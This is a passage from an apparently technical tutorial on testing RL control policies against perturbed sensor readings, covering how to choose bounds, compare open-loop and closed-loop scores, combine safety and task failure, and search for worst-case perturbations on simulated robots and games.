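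A local test requires every case to stay near its original, but a bound on W₁ limits only the average move. Raising the peak temperature of each of 100 logged days by 0.3 °C gives a distance of 0.3, and so does raising only one day's peak by 30 °C. A limit on the largest move of any one item does keep every case close. W₁ also ignores order. If the items are single hours, a shuffled log has a distance of zero from the real one. Treating each day as one item preserves the order within days, but the tester then has to choose a distance between days, which brings back the problems of time series.

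### Eleven readings with one bound

The hopper shows how much a common ε can hide. Chen and colleagues took a PPO policy with an undisturbed score of 3,548 and added a constant offset to one of its eleven readings at a time. These are the mean total rewards over 20 episodes for five of the readings:

| Reading with the offset | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torso angle | 3,581 | 3,576 | 3,469 | 3,584 |
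| Lower-leg joint angle | 3,498 | 3,541 | 3,154 | 3,098 |
| Torso height | 3,283 | 2,169 | 1,501 | 1,094 |
| Vertical velocity | 3,435 | 3,035 | 1,968 | 995 |
| Torso angular velocity | 3,476 | 3,396 | 1,627 | 415 |

An offset of 0.4 in the torso angle has no visible effect, but the same offset in the torso's angular velocity removes 88 per cent of the score. The variable to which the policy is most sensitive also changes with the size of the error. At 0.2 the policy is most sensitive to height and hardly affected by angular velocity, but at 0.4 an error in angular velocity lowers the score most. Fixed weights for the variables would therefore not capture the policy's sensitivity either.

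If every reading has the same bound of 0.4, a search for the worst case can concentrate on angular velocity and height, and its result may reveal little about the other readings. The experiment tests only one policy, with positive offsets applied to one reading at a time, so the flat row for the torso angle does not prove that errors in that reading are harmless. A negative offset or an error that changes from step to step could still matter.

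The figures are a reason to set each variable's limit by how large its sensor's error can be, and to report each variable's effect separately. They don't justify tighter limits for sensitive variables. If the angular velocity sensor can be off by 0.4, the failure is real and the engineer needs to know about it.

### Limits derived from a tolerated loss

Chen and colleagues propose to work backwards. The tester fixes β, the largest acceptable loss of discounted return, and their method computes the largest perturbations consistent with it. Each reading i gets its own limit rᵢ(s), which also depends on the current state s, since a robot about to fall tolerates less error than a stable one. The problem is to

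maximise E[ r₁(s) + … + rₙ(s) ] over the states that the undisturbed policy visits,

subject to J(π) − J(π_ν) ≤ β for every adversary ν that keeps each reading i within rᵢ(s).

Nobody can solve this exactly for a realistic robot, because the constraint covers every possible adversary and every course of events each could cause. The method finds an approximate solution in five steps.

1. Write the loss in terms of the *advantage* A(s,a), which measures how much better action a is in state s than the policy's average action there. A known identity gives J(π) − J(π_ν) = −E[A(s,a)] / (1 − γ), where the average is over the states and actions that occur under attack.
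2. Replace the states under attack, which are unknown in advance, with states from undisturbed runs. To compensate, add a penalty to the estimated loss, equal to a constant α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the false reading changes the policy's action probabilities.
3. Approximate the estimated loss for a small error δ by a quadratic formula, ½δᵀHδ − gᵀδ. The vector g holds the slopes, and the matrix H holds the curvature together with the penalty.
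4. Replace H with a larger matrix M that has entries only on its diagonal, so that each reading contributes separately. The constraint becomes E[ Σᵢ ( ½Mᵢrᵢ² + |gᵢ|rᵢ ) ] ≤ (1 − γ)β.
5. Solve for the limits, which gives rᵢ(s) = ( κ − |gᵢ(s)| ) / Mᵢ(s). The number κ is the same for all states and readings, and the tester estimates it from undisturbed runs:

κ² = ( 2(1 − γ)β + E[ Σᵢ gᵢ²/Mᵢ ] ) / E[ Σᵢ 1/Mᵢ ]

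Suppose, for example, that there is one state and two readings, with slopes of zero and curvatures M₁ = 1 and M₂ = 4. With β = 40 and γ = 0.99, the right-hand side of the constraint is 0.4. Then κ² = 0.8/1.25 = 0.64, so κ = 0.8. The limit is 0.8 for the first reading and 0.2 for the second, which has four times the curvature and so a quarter of the limit.

During the test, the program recomputes the limits at every step, and an attack algorithm can choose any false reading inside them. Chen and colleagues tried this on three simulated robots, with policies from four training methods and tolerances of 5, 10, 20 and 40. In 37 of these 48 settings (77 per cent), the largest loss that any of four attacks caused stayed within the tolerance. The method controls the damage much better than a common ε does. On the hopper, a common ε of 0.10 had produced losses between 0.6 and 162 depending on the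 training method, whereas a tolerance of 20 produced losses between 2.7 and 24.5.

The control weakens as the tolerance grows. At β = 40, the loss exceeded the tolerance in five of the twelve settings, and in three of those it was between 106 and 128. The control also depends heavily on α, which has to be tuned separately for each robot and training method. For the WocaR-PPO hopper policies at β = 40, lowering α from 0.2 to 0.15 raised the loss from 22 to 189. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the overshoot, but it is too large to be useful in practice. The limit is γ²G²/(2α(1 − γ)³), where G is the largest advantage in absolute value. With G = 1, α = 0.15 and γ = 0.99, it is more than three million, while the undisturbed hopper's discounted return is about 270.

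A policy can also fail while its return stays within the tolerance. With β = 40, one attack on the SA-PPO hopper policies reduced the discounted return from 256 to 227, well within the tolerance, but cut the total reward per episode from 3,203 to 1,198. At γ = 0.99, rewards after step 300 carry only 5 per cent of the total weight, so a robot that falls at that point loses most of its 1,000-step episode but little discounted return. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that discounting underweights later rewards and suggest using the average return instead. Until someone adapts the method, testers who use it should also report undiscounted reward.

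Even with a better score, fitting the limits to each policy gives each candidate a different test. A robust policy gets wider limits than a fragile one, and both then lose about β. The policies should therefore be compared by their limits rather than their scores. In these experiments, SA-PPO received wider limits than the other policies for nearly every reading of the hopper. The limits also shrink when the robot is about to fall, although a real sensor does not become more accurate then. The approach is close to circular for acceptance testing, because it adjusts the difficulty until the candidate passes. It is more useful as a design tool. If the computed limit for angular velocity is smaller than the available sensor's error, the engineer should look for a better sensor or retrain the policy.

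### Images

Pixel values share a scale, so images avoid the problem of mixed units, but the size of a change in pixel values is still a poor guide to how much it will harm performance. *RobustRLlib* includes a test of a model that controls two robot arms from camera images as they insert a battery into a computer mouse. The strongest blur changed the images by 13 per cent and reduced the model's performance to a third of its undisturbed level. The strongest brightness change altered the same images about seven times as much but barely affected performance. The result comes from one model, and the score measured how closely the arms followed a recorded demonstration, not whether the battery went in.

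A likely explanation is that blur removes the fine edges a robot needs to fit a battery into a slot, while a change in brightness preserves them. If a row of four pixels has values 0.50, 0.50, 0.54 and 0.54, blurring them all to 0.52 changes each by 0.02 and erases the edge. Brightening them all by 0.20 is a change ten times as large in L∞, but it leaves the edge as it was.

For such changes it makes more sense to bound the cause than the pixels. The tester can state a blur radius in pixels, a brightness factor or a camera displacement in centimetres, and compare it with what the real camera does when it vibrates or when the lights change. Each kind of change then needs its own bound, because there is no natural way to equate a pixel of blur with a 10 per cent change in brightness. A bound of 0.03 on every pixel instead covers all small patterns, including ones that no camera would produce,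 and excludes most changes in lighting.

### Ways to justify a bound

The most direct way to justify the size of the bound is to use the sensor's specification. Everett and colleagues tie ε to the system's known uncertainty in this way. The tester has to check whether the manufacturer gives a maximum error or a standard deviation. If errors follow a normal distribution, a limit of three standard deviations excludes about one reading in 370. The hopper's policy receives 11,000 numbers in a full episode, so about 30 would fall outside the limit, and a test within it would not cover every error that occurs. Delay also adds to the error. On a robot moving at 2 metres per second, a position reading that arrives 0.05 seconds late is off by 10 centimetres.

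The size of the bound can also be based on logs, which record how large the deviations were in operation. For the battery task, *RobustRLlib* reports an execution delay of 83 milliseconds and a command noise of 0.020 radians, both measured on the real robot. It uses these values for the second of four test levels, so the test includes milder and harsher conditions than those measured. With a longer log, a tester could use the 99th percentile of the difference between forecast and outcome. A test of false readings needs the gap between forecast and measured temperature, because that gap shows how wrong the controller's information is. The variation in temperature between days shows how much the weather changes.

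The method of Chen, Liu and Katz instead justifies a bound by the loss that can be tolerated. This shows how accurate the readings must be for a given policy, but it is not evidence that they will be that accurate.

Researchers should say when they chose a bound only by convention. *RobustRLlib* trains one family of policies with radii of 0.075 for the hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d, 0.15 for HalfCheetah and 8 brightness levels out of 255 for a racing game. It lets the mass of a robot's parts vary from 0.81 to 1.17 times normal in one test and from 0.03 to 32 times normal in another, because each test follows a different earlier project.

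### Reporting a curve

Even a well-founded bound is uncertain, and results can change abruptly just beyond it. The tester should choose one bound for the decision before seeing any results, and also run the test at several smaller and larger bounds. The hopper experiments by Chen and colleagues show what testing at a single bound would miss. The table gives the largest loss of discounted return that any of their four attacks caused, averaged over four training seeds. The last column gives the average height of each curve from ε = 0 to 0.20, with straight lines joining the points.

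| Policy | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 52.0 | 162.3 | 168.9 | 198.5 | 121 |
| SA-PPO | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 28.4 | 4 |
| ATLA-PPO | 17.3 | 78.7 | 103.0 | 136.8 | 67 |
| WocaR-PPO | 1.2 | 10.6 | 25.7 | 151.7 | 28 |

At a bound of 0.15, WocaR-PPO loses a quarter as much as ATLA-PPO, but at 0.20 it loses more than ATLA-PPO. A tester who used only one of these bounds would have been confident in a ranking that depended on which bound they chose.

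Mohan and colleagues summarise such curves by the area under them, which makes it easier to compare many policies. The averages in the last column are these areas divided by 0.20. WocaR-PPO has a clearly better average, but the average doesn't show its collapse at the end of the curve. The area also depends on where the curve stops, and WocaR-PPO would have looked even better if the experiment had ended at 0.15. Reports should therefore show the curve alongside any summary number.

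The curve also helps to check the search. A larger perturbation set contains all the smaller ones, so the true worst-case loss cannot fall as ε grows. If the measured loss falls by more than chance can explain, the search has missed a more damaging perturbation at the larger bound.

Finally, the curve shows the margin, which is how much the bound can grow before the controller fails. If the sensors justify a bound of 0.15 and the tester accepts a loss of up to 40, WocaR-PPO passes with a loss of 25.7. But it fails at a bound of 0.20, so sensor errors a third larger than specified could make it fail.

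## Choosing the score: actions at single points or behaviour over whole episodes

Most of the results so far are returns, which a tester can measure only by running whole episodes. Comparing single actions takes less work and needs no simulator. The tester feeds the frozen policy a recorded state, then a perturbed version of it, and measures how much the action changes. However, this method can rank two controllers in the wrong order.

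### Two families of score

An *open-loop* score compares actions at fixed data points without letting them affect what follows. For a policy that outputs continuous commands, the tester can use the largest change of action within the perturbation set:

Δ(s) = max ‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖, over all ŝ in B(s)

Here π(s) is the action the policy takes in state s. For a policy that picks from a list of actions, the tester can count the reference states at which no perturbation within the bound changes the choice. Driving researchers often measure the distance between the planned route and the one a human driver took instead.

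A *closed-loop* score comes from complete episodes, in which every action changes the next state.

| Score | Family | What it measures | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action shift | Open-loop | How far the command moves at each reference state | The policy and recorded states |
| Action agreement | Open-loop | How often the choice stays the same | The policy and recorded states |
| Return | Closed-loop | Total reward in an episode | A simulator or the real system |
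| Share kept | Closed-loop | Perturbed return divided by nominal return | The same, with perturbed and unperturbed runs |
| Failure rate | Closed-loop | Share of episodes that break a stated rule | The same, and a definition of failure |
| Worst episode | Closed-loop | The lowest result in the whole test | The same |

*CROP* (2021), a method for proving robustness, also uses a separate criterion for each family. The first is whether the action at a given state stays the same, and the second is a lower bound on the total reward.

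An open-loop result is enough if the policy picks its actions from a list and, at every state it visits in undisturbed operation, picks the same action throughout the perturbation set. The perturbed episodes are then the same as the undisturbed ones, because no false reading within the bound changes an action. Agreement at 99 per cent of states is a much weaker result. In an episode of 1,000 steps, about ten actions could change, and after the first change the policy may be in states that the reference data don't contain.

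This reasoning applies only to false readings. If the tester changes the true state, a good controller should often change its action too, and an agreement score would penalise the correct response.

### Two controllers in the wrong order

A small system shows how the two families can disagree. A single number x describes how far a machine is from its target position, and u is the controller's command. At each step

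x′ = 1.2x + u

so without control any displacement grows by 20 per cent per step. The controller reads x + e, where the error e is at most 0.1 in either direction. The machine starts on target and fails if x goes beyond 0.2 on either side. Controller A uses u = −0.3 times its reading and controller B uses u = −1.0 times its reading. Substituting these commands gives

A: x′ = 0.9x − 0.3e

B: x′ = 0.2x − 1.0e

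An error of 0.1 moves A's command by 0.03 and B's by 0.10, so A wins the open-loop test easily.

Next, suppose the error is drawn independently and uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1 at each step. Its variance is 0.1²/3, or 0.0033. In the long run, the variance v of A's position satisfies v = 0.81v + 0.09 × 0.0033, which gives a standard deviation of 0.040. The same calculation for B gives 0.059, so A again does better, this time in a closed-loop test. The failure limit is five standard deviations from A's target, so the tester would probably never see A fail.

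Finally, suppose the sensor always reads 0.1 too low. After t steps, A's position is 0.3 × (1 − 0.9ᵗ) and B's is 0.125 × (1 − 0.2ᵗ).

| Test | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest action shift | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Standard deviation of position, random error | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| Position after 10 steps, constant error | 0.195 | just under 0.125 |
| Position after 11 steps, constant error | 0.206 (failed) | just under 0.125 |
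| Position approached in the long run, if the run continued | 0.30 | 0.125 |

A drifts towards 0.30 and fails at step 11. A test of ten steps would have passed it.

The reason is how long each controller takes to undo a mistake. One false reading pushes A by only 0.03, but 90 per cent of that push remains after one step and 81 per cent after two. If the errors all have the same sign, the pushes add up to 0.03/(1 − 0.9) = 0.30. B gets a larger push of 0.10 but removes four-fifths of it at the next step, so its pushes add up to 0.10/(1 − 0.2) = 0.125. Random errors mostly cancel, which favours A's small pushes and hides its slow recovery.

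The constant error is also the worst case for B. B's distance after each step is at most 0.2 times its present distance plus 0.1, so no sequence of errors within the bound can take it past 0.125. The largest constant error that A can tolerate indefinitely is 0.067, compared with 0.16 for B, so B is more than twice as robust by that measure.

A controller that ignored its sensor and always output u = 0 would do better than either on the open-loop test, because its action shift would be exactly zero. But starting from a displacement of 0.01, it would fail after 17 steps even with no sensor error.

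### How changed actions change the states

The open-loop test always judges A at the recorded positions, but in operation A's earlier actions take it to positions that the recording may not contain. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of learned driving systems, gives the same reason for disagreements between open-loop and closed-loop driving tests. The planner is scored in situations that an expert driver reached in the open-loop test, and in situations that its own actions led to in the closed-loop test.

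Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how far the visited states can shift. They describe a policy by its *occupancy*, the share of time it spends in each state, with later steps discounted by γ. The distance D between two occupancies is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no states in common. If false readings are never off by more than ε, then

D(undisturbed, perturbed) ≤ γ · L_P · L_π · ε / (2(1 − γ))

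The constant L_π is the most that the policy's action can change per unit of change in its observation. L_P is the corresponding constant for the environment, the most that the probabilities of the next states can change per unit of change in the action. The proof follows an error through the loop:

1. A false reading changes the action by at most L_π · ε.
2. That changes the probabilities of the next states by at most L_P · L_π · ε.
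3. The same can happen at every later step, and the earlier changes persist. Summing over all steps with discounting multiplies the change by γ/(1 − γ), and the factor of one half comes from the definition of D.

At γ = 0.99 the whole multiplier is 49.5. Since D cannot exceed 1, the formula gives no information about D once L_P · L_π · ε exceeds 1/49.5, or about 0.02.

That is a very small allowance. Suppose a random gust with a standard deviation of 0.05 also pushes the machine in the example at each step. L_P is then about 16. For controller A, L_π is 0.3 and ε is 0.1, so the product is 0.48 and the formula limits D to 24, which is too high to constrain it. The formula becomes informative only when the error is below about 0.004 for A and about 0.0013 for B. It is therefore more favourable to A, the controller that fails, because it depends on how strongly a controller reacts but not on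 whether the reaction brings the machine back.

Without the gusts, the formula doesn't apply. Each action then leads to one exact position, so two slightly different actions lead to two different positions. By the measure behind L_P, these positions are completely different however close together they are, so no finite L_P exists. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this smoothness assumption often fails for continuous control. They use the result to explain why the constant α in their method needs separate tuning, and a loose bound is enough for that purpose.

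### When a different action costs nothing

An agreement score can also produce the opposite error, because it counts a large change of action as a failure even when the change is harmless. In Pong, when the paddle is at the top edge of the screen, "up" and "stay" have the same effect, so switching between them does not affect play. Similarly, a car can often pass an obstacle on either side.

Everett and colleagues trace the problem to two differences between control and classification. Unlike a training photograph, which has a correct label, a state has no single correct action, so the tester can judge actions only by their effects on the system. Classification tests also typically penalise all wrong labels equally, but steering into a pedestrian is a much worse mistake than steering slightly wide. Their certification method therefore compares actions by estimated future reward.

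Some theory takes agreement as the right standard. *Adversarial Robustness of RL* (Li, 2024) assumes that the best action at a state is also the best at every state in its perturbation set. Under this assumption, a policy exists that is optimal both with and without perturbations. Li proves that exceptions to the assumption occur only within ε of states where several actions are equally good or the best action changes abruptly, and describes these regions as nearly empty in practical tasks. They may well contain only a small share of all states, but they matter for testing because a controller often has to choose between braking and continuing where the best action changes. The regions also widen as ε grows, so they matter more under larger perturbations.

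In the hopper experiments by Chen and colleagues, one search looks for the false reading that most changes the policy's action probabilities. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this type of search ignores reward and safety cost. With ε at 0.10, Chen and colleagues' search reduced the PPO policies' discounted return by 28, from 269. Their strongest search, which targets the return itself, reduced it by 162 within the same bound. Neither search is exact, so the first may have missed some larger changes of action. Even so, a tester who assumed that the largest change of action does the most harm would have badly underestimated the possible loss.

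### Open-loop and closed-loop results for the same planners

Research on driving provides some evidence of how often the two kinds of test disagree. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for planners that other groups had tested both ways. The closed-loop score, measured on short simulated routes, is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for each infraction.

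Wang and colleagues compared this score with the average distance between the planned route and the human driver's for seven planners. The planner closest to the human, with an error of 0.73, had the second-lowest driving score (38 out of 100). The planner with the highest driving score, 66, had an error of 0.92. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between error and driving score, although the figures in its table give −0.14. A useful error measure would have a correlation close to −1, and with only seven planners neither value is distinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a small network matched the best open-loop results of its time using only the car's own speed and acceleration. Like the controller that ignores its sensor, it had no information about the road.

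An open-loop score based on a plan's consequences agrees much better with closed-loop results. The NAVSIM benchmark checks each planned four-second trajectory for collisions, leaving the road and progress. Over eight planners, its score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score. However, SafeDrive, which had the best collision score, came third in the open-loop test and fifth in the closed-loop test. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overcautious driving, since the simulator penalises slowness. That may be part of the reason, but two planners that made less progress than SafeDrive in the open-loop test did better in the simulator.

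None of these tests used perturbations, so they are indirect evidence about robustness scores. They do suggest combining the two kinds of test. In this simulator, a closed-loop test takes hours per planner, and an open-loop test is orders of magnitude faster. The tester can use an open-loop score to find reference states where small perturbations change the action a lot, then start episodes from those states. The tester also needs to start some episodes from states where the action hardly changes, because controller A's weakness would not show up in the open-loop search.

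### When a good return hides danger

A closed-loop test can still mislead if its score leaves out something important. Return combines all the rewards and penalties in an episode into one number, so a reward for speed can offset the penalty for dangerous behaviour. A hazard that the reward function omits does not affect the return.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by running each frozen policy for 10,000 undisturbed episodes. One of its tasks, SafetyAnt, gives the four-legged Ant a speed limit. Two of the training methods, PPO and its predecessor TRPO, maximise only reward. The other two, PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag, add a penalty for unsafe behaviour and adjust its weight during training to keep the safety cost near a target.

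At each step t the environment reports a safety cost cₜ, and the tester sets a budget d for the whole episode. CORE-RL then combines two kinds of failure:

F = 1 if the policy misses its goal or Σₜ cₜ > d, and F = 0 otherwise

reliability = 1 − the average of F over all episodes

The tester defines the goal, which here was to complete the task without ending the episode early. The budget was 100. The table gives results for six of the twelve policies.

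| Task and policy | Failed the task | Broke the safety limit | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyAnt, TRPO | 1.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| SafetyAnt, TRPO-Lag | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| SafetyAnt, PPO | 15.6% | 97.5% | 99.1% |
| SafetyCar, PPO | 0.0% | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| SafetyCar, PPO-Lag | 10.1% | 3.7% | 13.7% |
| SafetyCar, TRPO-Lag | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% |

The TRPO policy for SafetyAnt performed excellently on the task but broke the safety limit in nearly every episode. GS and colleagues accept a policy if its failure rate is at most 5 per cent after allowing for the limited number of episodes. The TRPO-Lag policy for SafetyCar, in the last row, would pass if judged on either the task or safety alone. It fails on the combined measure because its task and safety failures mostly occur in different episodes, which brings its total failure rate to 5.1 per cent after the allowance.

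A separate safety score can improve because the controller fails its task more often. When GS and colleagues added noise to the SafetyCar PPO policy's observations, set at 5 per cent of each reading's range, the share of episodes over the safety limit fell from 19.5 to 14.6 per cent. But the car now failed its task in 70 per cent of episodes, and the combined failure rate rose to 74.5 per cent.

The combined measure also has weaknesses. Every episode over the safety budget of 100 counts the same, whether its cost is 101 or 1,000. The result also depends on the budget chosen, which here is four times the target of 25 that the Lag policies had in training. A report should therefore give the measure's two parts and the distribution of costs alongside the combined measure. GS and colleagues also trained only one policy per method and task, so their figures describe those policies and cannot be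 used to rank the training methods.

The return can also mislead testers because a perturbation can raise it while making the controller unsafe. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, consider the policy with the highest return among those that keep their safety cost within a limit. Any policy with a higher return must exceed the limit, so if false readings raise this policy's return, they also make it unsafe. For example, if a car is rewarded for arriving quickly and its sensor places an obstacle farther away than it is, the car drives faster and collects more reward until it crashes. A tester who recorded only the return would take the increase as a sign of robustness.

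Trained policies are seldom exactly optimal, so a small rise in return does not prove that a policy has become unsafe. However, Liu and colleagues found that an adversary that maximised the reward was highly effective at causing unsafe behaviour. They measure an adversary by the change in safety cost and the change in return, and a robustness test should record both.

### Share of nominal performance

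Returns from different tasks have different scales, so testers often divide the perturbed return by the nominal one. A policy whose return falls from 400 to 300 scores 75 per cent. This ratio measures stability, so a mediocre policy can still score highly.

In the HalfCheetah experiments by Chen and colleagues, with ε at 0.05, PPO kept 80 per cent of its discounted return under the strongest attack and WocaR-PPO kept 98 per cent. But PPO's return was higher without an attack, and it was still slightly higher under attack, at 337 compared with 325. This difference is well within the variation between training seeds, so the two performed about equally well under attack. Reporting only the percentages would have made WocaR-PPO seem much better.

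The share also depends on where the reward scale has its zero. The hopper's 734 points under the strongest search are 23 per cent of its nominal 3,168, which sounds as if the robot still did about a quarter of its job. But standing still earns about 1,000, so a better measure is

(J_perturbed − J_base) / (J_nominal − J_base)

where J_base is the score of some simple baseline. With J_base at 1,000, the hopper's result is −12 per cent, meaning that it did worse than standing still. Its result under random noise changes much less, from 92 to 88 per cent. For the Ant that ran the wrong way under attack, the plain share is −15 per cent, which has no clear meaning without a baseline.

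*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) uses the gap between nominal and worst-case return as its scale. It adjusts an adversary's strength so that a chosen fraction of this gap remains achievable at each state. This suits the paper's purpose of training policies against attacks of manageable strength. It is less suitable for comparing candidates, because each candidate has its own worst case. A policy with a disastrous worst case has a wide gap, so the same loss takes up a smaller fraction of it. A comparison should use the same baseline for all candidates and report the raw returns beside the normalised ones.

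### What an average conceals

With ε at 0.20, four attacks separately reduced the discounted return of the PPO policies for HalfCheetah from a nominal 422 to 322, 281, 117 and 22. The average is 185, or 44 per cent of nominal, while the strongest attack left 5 per cent. The average depends on which attacks the tester includes. Without the mildest, random noise, it falls to 33 per cent. An average over perturbations has a clear meaning only if their mix matches how often each occurs in operation. No such frequencies exist for algorithms that search for damaging perturbations, so for those the tester should report the lowest result at each bound.

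Averaging over reference items can hide a pattern in the failures. Suppose a tester runs 100 episodes from each of 100 starting states and finds an overall failure rate of 5 per cent. The controller may fail occasionally from every state, or it may fail every time from five states and never from the rest. In the second case, an operator could keep the system away from those five states, and an engineer would know where to look for the fault. To distinguish these cases, the report should list the failure rate for each starting state.

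The lowest episode score can reveal failures that an average hides, but it depends on the number of episodes. Running more episodes can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, so a candidate tested on 1,000 episodes will tend to look worse than an equally good one tested on 100. Minima are therefore comparable only when the candidates have run equal numbers of episodes. The average of the worst 5 per cent of episodes is steadier, because a single unlucky episode has less influence on it.

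## Generating the test cases: random sampling and worst-case search

After settling the reference data, the bound and the score, the tester has to choose which perturbations to run. A perturbation set contains infinitely many, but a test can cover perhaps a few thousand. The tester can draw them at random, lay them out on a grid, or use an algorithm that searches for damaging ones.

### Random sampling

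The usual program draws an error for each reading uniformly between −ε and ε, adds the errors to the true readings and passes the result to the policy. It repeats this at every step and records the score at the end of the episode. A perturbed episode takes hardly more computation than an ordinary one, and the tester doesn't need access to the policy's internals.

Random sampling is poor at finding rare failures, and it gets worse as the number of readings grows. Suppose that a policy's command shifts by the sum of the errors in its n readings. The largest possible shift is nε, when every error is at its limit and has the harmful sign. Random errors partly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of only ε√(n/3). The largest shift is therefore √(3n) times the typical one:

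| Observation | Number of readings | Largest shift divided by typical random shift |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 5.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 7.1 |
| Ant | 111 | 18 |
| Image of 100 by 100 pixels | 10,000 | 173 |

With eleven readings, fewer than one random draw in 500 produces at least half of the largest possible shift in the harmful direction. If a robot falls only after three such shifts in a row, a tester can expect fewer than one fall in 125,000 full episodes. Real policies respond in more complicated ways, but random changes to their readings also tend to cancel out, which makes random noise look mild.

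When a controller receives only one reading per step, random errors cannot cancel within the step, and testing with them can be very informative. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, trained policies that decide each month whether to give a simulated prostate cancer patient a drug. The policies observe the level of a blood marker relative to its level before treatment, and are scored by the number of months before the tumour grows to 1.2 times its original size. Random errors of up to about 20 per cent in the marker cut the average score from 50 to 33 months for a policy trained on exact measurements. The simulation requires treatment to restart when the measured marker returns to its original level, but a reading that is 18 per cent too low can hide the growth until the tumour has passed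 the limit.

### Grids

A grid uses evenly spaced error values instead of random ones. With three values per reading (−ε, 0 and ε), the hopper's eleven readings give 3¹¹ = 177,147 combinations. Holding each combination for one full episode would take 16 days of simulated time. HalfCheetah's 17 readings give 129 million combinations, and the Ant's 111 give about 10⁵³. If the error can also change from step to step, each additional step multiplies the number of test cases by the number of combinations.

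Varying one reading at a time takes far fewer episodes than testing a full grid. In their hopper experiment, Chen and colleagues offset each reading by four different amounts, which took 44 settings of 20 episodes, or 880 episodes. But such a sweep cannot reveal harm that comes from two errors together. Full grids are best for two or three quantities that stay fixed during an episode, such as friction and payload. The tester can then map the results and see where failures begin, although a narrow failure region may still lie between the grid points.

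### Fresh errors and held errors

In a random test, the program can draw a fresh error at every step, or draw one at the start and hold it for the whole episode. The average of ten fresh errors has a standard deviation of 0.18ε, while a held error has a standard deviation of 0.58ε however long it lasts. In the example of the two controllers, only the held error made controller A fail.

Results on the hopper give a rough idea of how much this can matter. With ε at 0.20, fresh random errors in all eleven readings lowered the discounted return of Chen and colleagues' PPO policies by 5.5 points from 269, or 2 per cent. A constant offset of 0.2 in the torso height alone lowered one PPO policy's total reward by 39 per cent. Discounting gives little weight to a late fall, but this difference in scoring is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

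Electrical noise in a sensor resembles an error redrawn at each time step, and a badly calibrated sensor or a worn motor resembles an error held constant. Many real systems have both kinds of error, so the tester should run both kinds of test and report the results separately.

### Searching one step at a time

Instead of drawing errors at random, a worst-case search uses optimisation to find the error in the perturbation set that most raises or lowers a quantity the tester has chosen. These methods look for damaging errors around a given situation, unlike the search for boundary states in Super Mario Bros., which looked for dangerous situations.

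| Search | What it optimises | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | Lowest estimated value of the false state | The value network and its gradients |
| MAD | Largest change in the action probabilities | The policy network and its gradients |
| SA-RL | Lowest total reward over the episode | A simulator and the ability to run the policy |
| PA-AD | Lowest total reward, by way of chosen changes in the action | A simulator, the policy network and its gradients |
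| Differential evolution | Lowest total reward for a short list of numbers | A simulator and the ability to run the policy |

Critic and MAD both use projected gradient descent. The program starts from a point in the perturbation set and computes the gradient of the chosen quantity. It takes a small step in the direction that strengthens the attack, moves any reading that has left the set back to the edge, and repeats.

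The Critic search is named after the critic, a network that many algorithms train alongside the policy to estimate the return from each state. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the search looks for the false state to which this network assigns the lowest value. That value is only loosely related to damage, because even a false reading that describes a hopeless posture can lead the policy to an action that suits the robot's true posture. A tester may also lack the critic, because a controller doesn't need it in operation.

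The MAD (maximal action difference) search needs only the policy. It maximises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the action probabilities for the true and the false reading. This divergence has its minimum, zero, at the true reading, so its gradient there is also zero. A search that started there would never move, so the program has to start from a randomly shifted point. MAD also does not distinguish harmful changes of action from harmless ones, which is why it did much less damage to the hopper than the strongest search.

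### Adversaries that plan ahead

Critic and MAD choose each error without regard to what follows. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this weakness with an agent walking near a trap. A short-sighted adversary only prevents the best action at the current step, while a stronger one may accept a harmless step now because it brings the agent closer to the trap.

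Planning of this kind is a reinforcement learning problem. The adversary observes the true state, chooses a false reading as its action, and receives the negative of the policy's reward. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues introduced a search method, which Sun and colleagues call SA-RL, that trains a network on this problem directly. It treats the policy as a black box, but it has to learn a separate error for every reading, which for images means every pixel.

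PA-AD (policy adversarial actor-director) divides the work between two parts:

1. The *director*, a trained network, observes the true state and picks a direction in which to change the policy's action. In a driving task, for example, the direction could be "steer further left".
2. The *actor*, an optimisation program, looks within the perturbation set for the false reading that moves the action as far as possible in that direction.
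3. The policy acts on the false reading, and the environment moves to its next state.
4. The training algorithm rewards the director with the negative of the policy's reward, so that it learns which changes do the most harm over the whole episode.

The director learns one number per motor, or one choice from the list of actions, which is usually far less than an error for every reading. Sun and colleagues prove that the best possible director, paired with an exact actor, still reaches the true worst case. Searching over directions is enough because at least one of the most damaging adversaries always pushes the action as far as the bound permits in some direction. The proof does not guarantee that training will find that director, and in practice the actor's solution is often approximate.

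SA-RL is optimal in the same theoretical sense, but it performed poorly in Pong. With a bound of 0.0002 per pixel, a policy that normally scored 21 still scored 20 under SA-RL, so a tester who had used only SA-RL would have called the policy robust. PA-AD, with the same number of training steps, lowered its score to −21, the lowest possible. Even the simple one-step attack of Huang and colleagues from 2017 lowered it to −10.

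On simulated robots the two methods are closer. Sun and colleagues report these total rewards for PPO policies:

| Robot and bound | No perturbation | Random | MAD | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 636 | 160 |
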